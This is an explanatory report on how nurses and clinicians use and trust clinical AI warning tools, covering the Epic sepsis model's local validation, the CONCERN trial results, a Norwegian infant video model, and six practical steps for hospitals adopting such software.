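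A nurse can pass on a model's output without being able to defend it. In *A Heart Rate Variability–Derived Decision Support Tool for Prognostication*, five of six emergency nurses were comfortable handing a tool's report to a physician, but only two of them were comfortable interpreting it. The nurse caring for the invented patient would be in a stronger position if she called about his breathing, pulse and colour, then mentioned the 18%.

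Sendak and colleagues, who developed Sepsis Watch, attribute its acceptance to factors other than explanation. In *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (2020), they recommend defining the problem in context, building relationships with the staff involved, respecting their professional discretion and setting up ongoing feedback.

### The Epic sepsis model

Duke's staff built their own model, but most hospitals buy one. The best-known warning about buying is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Wong and colleagues (2021), in JAMA Internal Medicine, tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

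The model raised no alerts for the patients it missed, so the explanations shown with alerts could not have revealed those patients. A nurse who found the reasons for each alert sensible might have trusted the model more than was justified.

Epic released a revised version in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. It relied less on physicians' antibiotic orders, which, like Duke's blood cultures, show that somebody already suspects infection. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore don't describe the revised version, but a hospital still needs to measure how well it works on its own wards.

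### A warning system built on nurses' worry

The strongest evidence that a warning system can help patients comes from CONCERN, which researchers at Columbia University and their partners developed. Most such systems rely on vital signs and laboratory results. CONCERN instead uses signs in the record that a nurse is worried. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who checks vital signs every two hours when ward policy requires checks only every six. Another sign is withholding a scheduled heart drug because the patient's pulse is lower than usual. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely look at the concerns that nurses document, and the developers wanted to make those concerns visible.

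Staff saw a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name on the list that opened when they logged in. The icon did not interrupt them. Double-clicking it opened a second screen that showed the factors behind the score, a trend line covering up to 72 hours, and how the patient compared with others in the hospital. Clicking a factor showed the entries it came from. Nurses, physicians and other prescribers all had the same display.

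Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems to use CONCERN or continue as usual. The figures below come from the preprint; Nature Medicine published the trial in April 2025.

| | With CONCERN | Without | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
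| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | – |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 36% lower risk |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 9% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unexpected transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher risk |

The preprint reports that stays were 11.2% shorter, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 corresponds to a reduction of 8.6%. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The researchers argue that moving patients to intensive care earlier may have saved some of them, so the increase in transfers is not necessarily a harm.

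NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. This probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because 12 of the 37 units without CONCERN were intensive care units, compared with nine of the 37 with it, and the percentages are not adjusted for this difference. Applying the adjusted reduction of 36% to the 0.95% rate gives about one fewer death for every 300 patients, which is still a large benefit.

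The count also includes only patients whose first recorded event was death, so it leaves out anyone who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there. These unexpected transfers were about 0.2 percentage points more common with CONCERN. Even if all the extra patients had died, they would account for only about half of the 0.4-point difference in deaths.

The trial tested the system as a whole, not its explanations separately. Units with CONCERN had the icon, the second screen, training and early meetings with staff, while the other units had none of these, so no unit had the icon without the second screen. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that showing the factors may have helped physicians accept nurses' concerns sooner. This is plausible, but the icon alone might have had the same effect.

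According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's publicity piece *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the trial found that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. But the preprint takes this figure from earlier research.

An older trial shows that accurate alerts are not enough to improve patients' outcomes. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (Bailey and colleagues, 2013) tested a system in which 10.4% of patients with alerts died, compared with 1.2% of those without. Telling a nurse about the alerts made no difference to deaths or transfers among the patients the system identified. The trial covered 19,116 patients at one hospital, and the alerts went to the nurse manager, according to *Predicting Patient Deterioration*. CONCERN's icon reached everyone caring for the patient, which may be one reason it did better,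 but the two systems also used different data and the trials were years apart.

### Why staff trusted CONCERN, or didn't

For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribers who had used CONCERN for one to six months. The clinicians mostly judged its accuracy by whether it matched their own impression of the patient. They trusted it more when it did and less when it didn't, for instance when the icon was green (low risk) for a patient who worried them. Some were less bothered by disagreement because they treated the score as one piece of information among many.

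Participants also wanted to know which factors contributed to a score, and several looked for the single reading that had turned it yellow. Often there is no such reading, because the model combines many. Nobody asked for an accuracy figure, but when prompted, participants said one would help. Stories from colleagues mattered too, and one physician said that hearing how someone had caught a deteriorating patient early would be very persuasive.

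A nurse's agreement with the score is a particularly poor test of CONCERN. Like the invented model in the first section, which responded to how often nurses took observations, CONCERN partly reflects the nurse's own opinion. This gives it a great advantage over a model that uses only vital signs, because it can pick up her worry about a patient's grey colour even if nobody has recorded it. But if she tells a physician that she is worried and that the score is red, the physician may count the same worry twice. A display that names "vital sign frequency" as the main factor gives both of them a chance to notice the overlap.

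Nurses can also learn from the same explanation how to change the score. Some said they had altered their documentation, or would, to make the icon match their view of the patient. This could help a patient whose nurse is right to worry, but it changes the patterns the model learned from and adds to nurses' paperwork. One nurse tried it, but the score did not change, and she wondered whether she was entering the data incorrectly.

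The interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, so participants may have held back criticism. None of them worked in intensive care.

### A graph instead of a standard explanation

Developers in Norway spent 18 months looking for an explanation that clinicians would find useful. Their model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They had worked on methods like those in earlier sections, but none produced an explanation that satisfied clinicians. Asking the clinicians what they wanted did not help either, because they struggled to imagine using AI. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the project as three clinicians tried the software with nine infants.

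The team then showed the clinicians the model's estimate without an explanation and waited for questions. The estimate for the second infant was 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them asked whether she could see what in the video had led to the estimate. The developers also watched the three clinicians settle a disagreement about another child by repeatedly replaying the same ten seconds of video.

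This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of video. When the third infant's graph rose near the end, the clinicians replayed that part, saw a clenched fist, and decided it was probably a coincidence. The graph showed them which part of the video to check, but not what the model had responded to.

The model put the eighth infant's risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, but the clinicians had judged it to be low. The lead clinician first asked herself what she had missed. She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the infant did not do well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to watch the child more closely.

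Sporsem and colleagues conclude that clinicians needed a way to compare the model's output with their own assessment more than they needed an explanation of how it worked. The case supports this, but the team did not test the graph against standard explanations in the clinic, and nobody yet knew which infants had cerebral palsy. The study therefore cannot show that the clinicians' trust was deserved. The researchers warn of an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians assume that the model reasons as they do. Two of the researchers were also participants, and the hospital and university may profit from the software.

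A ward could use a similar graph of a patient's estimated risk over time. If the invented patient's estimate had been 6% at midnight, 9% at 4 a.m. and 18% now, his nurse could check what had changed since 4 a.m. One cardiologist in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said that an estimate of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would be a reason to call the patient at once. Unlike the clinicians in Norway, the nurse cannot replay the night, so she can only compare the graph with the chart, her memory and the patient's current condition.

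### Six steps for a hospital

These studies and the experiments in earlier sections suggest six steps, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Validate the model on local patients | Direct evidence from the Epic model's results at Michigan |
| Run it silently before staff see it | Judgement |
| Train nurses on its known errors | Interviews support training in general; the focus on errors is judgement |
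| Tell staff what happened to patients | Interviews link feedback to trust, but not to better decisions |
| Protect nurses who override it | Surveys and interviews show the need; the remedy is judgement |
| Track how often staff follow right and wrong advice | Experiments show the danger; the method for wards is judgement |

To validate the model locally, the hospital runs it on its own past patients and compares the estimates with what happened. If 200 of them had an estimate of about 18%, around 36 should have deteriorated, though the number would usually fall between 25 and 47 by chance. If only 20 did, the model overestimates the risk on this ward. The hospital should repeat the check for groups that the model may handle badly, such as people on dialysis, and count the patients whose deterioration the model missed.

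The next step is silent running, in which the model runs on live data for some weeks while its output stays hidden. This can reveal faults that don't show up in old records, such as laboratory results that arrive too late to be useful. It is also the last chance to see what happens to patients when nobody responds to the alerts.

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through in that time and 40 deteriorate. The model would have raised alerts for 150, including 27 of the 40. Nurses had already called a physician about 20 of those 27 before the alert would have appeared. Staff would therefore have to answer 150 alerts to help seven patients they might otherwise have reached later. That may be worthwhile, but it is much less impressive than 27 out of 40. Counting only these seven also addresses the Duke physicians' complaint about calls that gave them no new information.

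CONCERN's developers introduced the tool at one health system and checked its performance there before introducing it at the second a year later.

**Training on known errors.** At Duke, the training included cases in which the model had detected sepsis hours before the diagnosis. Such examples encourage trust whether or not the model is reliable. Nurses should also see false alerts and patients who deteriorated without an alert, ideally from the silent period on their own ward. For each case, the trainer can ask what nurses could have noticed at the bedside that would have exposed the mistake. In the wound care experiment, people with specialist training accepted wrong advice less often, so teaching nurses more about deterioration may work as well as teaching them about the software.

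Training has to continue after the launch. CONCERN's developers produced presentations, pocket cards and posters, yet some of the clinicians Schwartz and colleagues interviewed understood the system poorly. A few said they had received no education about it. The pandemic had limited in-person teaching. Nurses in the studies reviewed in *Capabilities of computerized decision support systems supporting the nursing process* also named insufficient training as a barrier, and said that comprehensive training and involvement in development helped.

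**Feedback on outcomes.** After her shift ends, a nurse may never learn whether an alert was right. She can then judge the software only by whether it agrees with her. She will still hear stories, but dramatic rescues are more likely to be retold than false alarms. A monthly summary could describe ten alerts chosen at random and every deterioration that the software missed. Physicians should receive it too, since at Duke they were the ones who asked for feedback.

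**Protection for nurses who override.** Only 38% of the nurses in Black Book's poll felt safe overriding AI, and the Duke physicians had a similar fear of lawsuits. The hospital should state in writing that a nurse may reject an alert after assessing the patient, and that managers will not count overrides against her. A short reason, such as "pain, breathing settled after treatment", should be enough. The rule also has to cover a nurse who calls for help when the score is low. Managers should investigate a bad outcome in the same way whether or not she followed the software. Otherwise, following it becomes the safer choice for her even when she thinks it is wrong.

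Once staff respond to alerts, an alert that led them to prevent a deterioration looks the same in the record as a false alarm. Experienced clinicians therefore need to review a sample of alerts and decide, from what staff knew at the time, whether each patient needed a physician. They should learn how the patient fared only after they have decided.

Suppose they review 120 alerts from the first three months and the same number from the next three.

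| | First three months | Next three months |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a physician, and the nurse called | 27 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Did not need one, but the nurse called | 63 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Agreement with the software | 75% | 91% |

The rise in agreement is as misleading here as in the earlier example of 100 recommendations, because nurses had almost stopped telling good alerts from bad ones. The reviewers should also look at a sample of patients without alerts, because a nurse may skip a check when the software shows a low risk, and the reviewers would miss this if they looked only at alerts.

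The hospital also needs to monitor the software. CONCERN automatically checked that every type of data was arriving in its usual volume and emailed staff if something was wrong. If the display includes similar past patients, someone must keep that collection up to date. When the supplier changes the model, the hospital should validate it again and run the new version silently before replacing the old one. Before launch, the hospital should also decide what would make it switch the alerts off, such as a set number of missed deteriorations in a month, because the decision is harder once staff depend on them.
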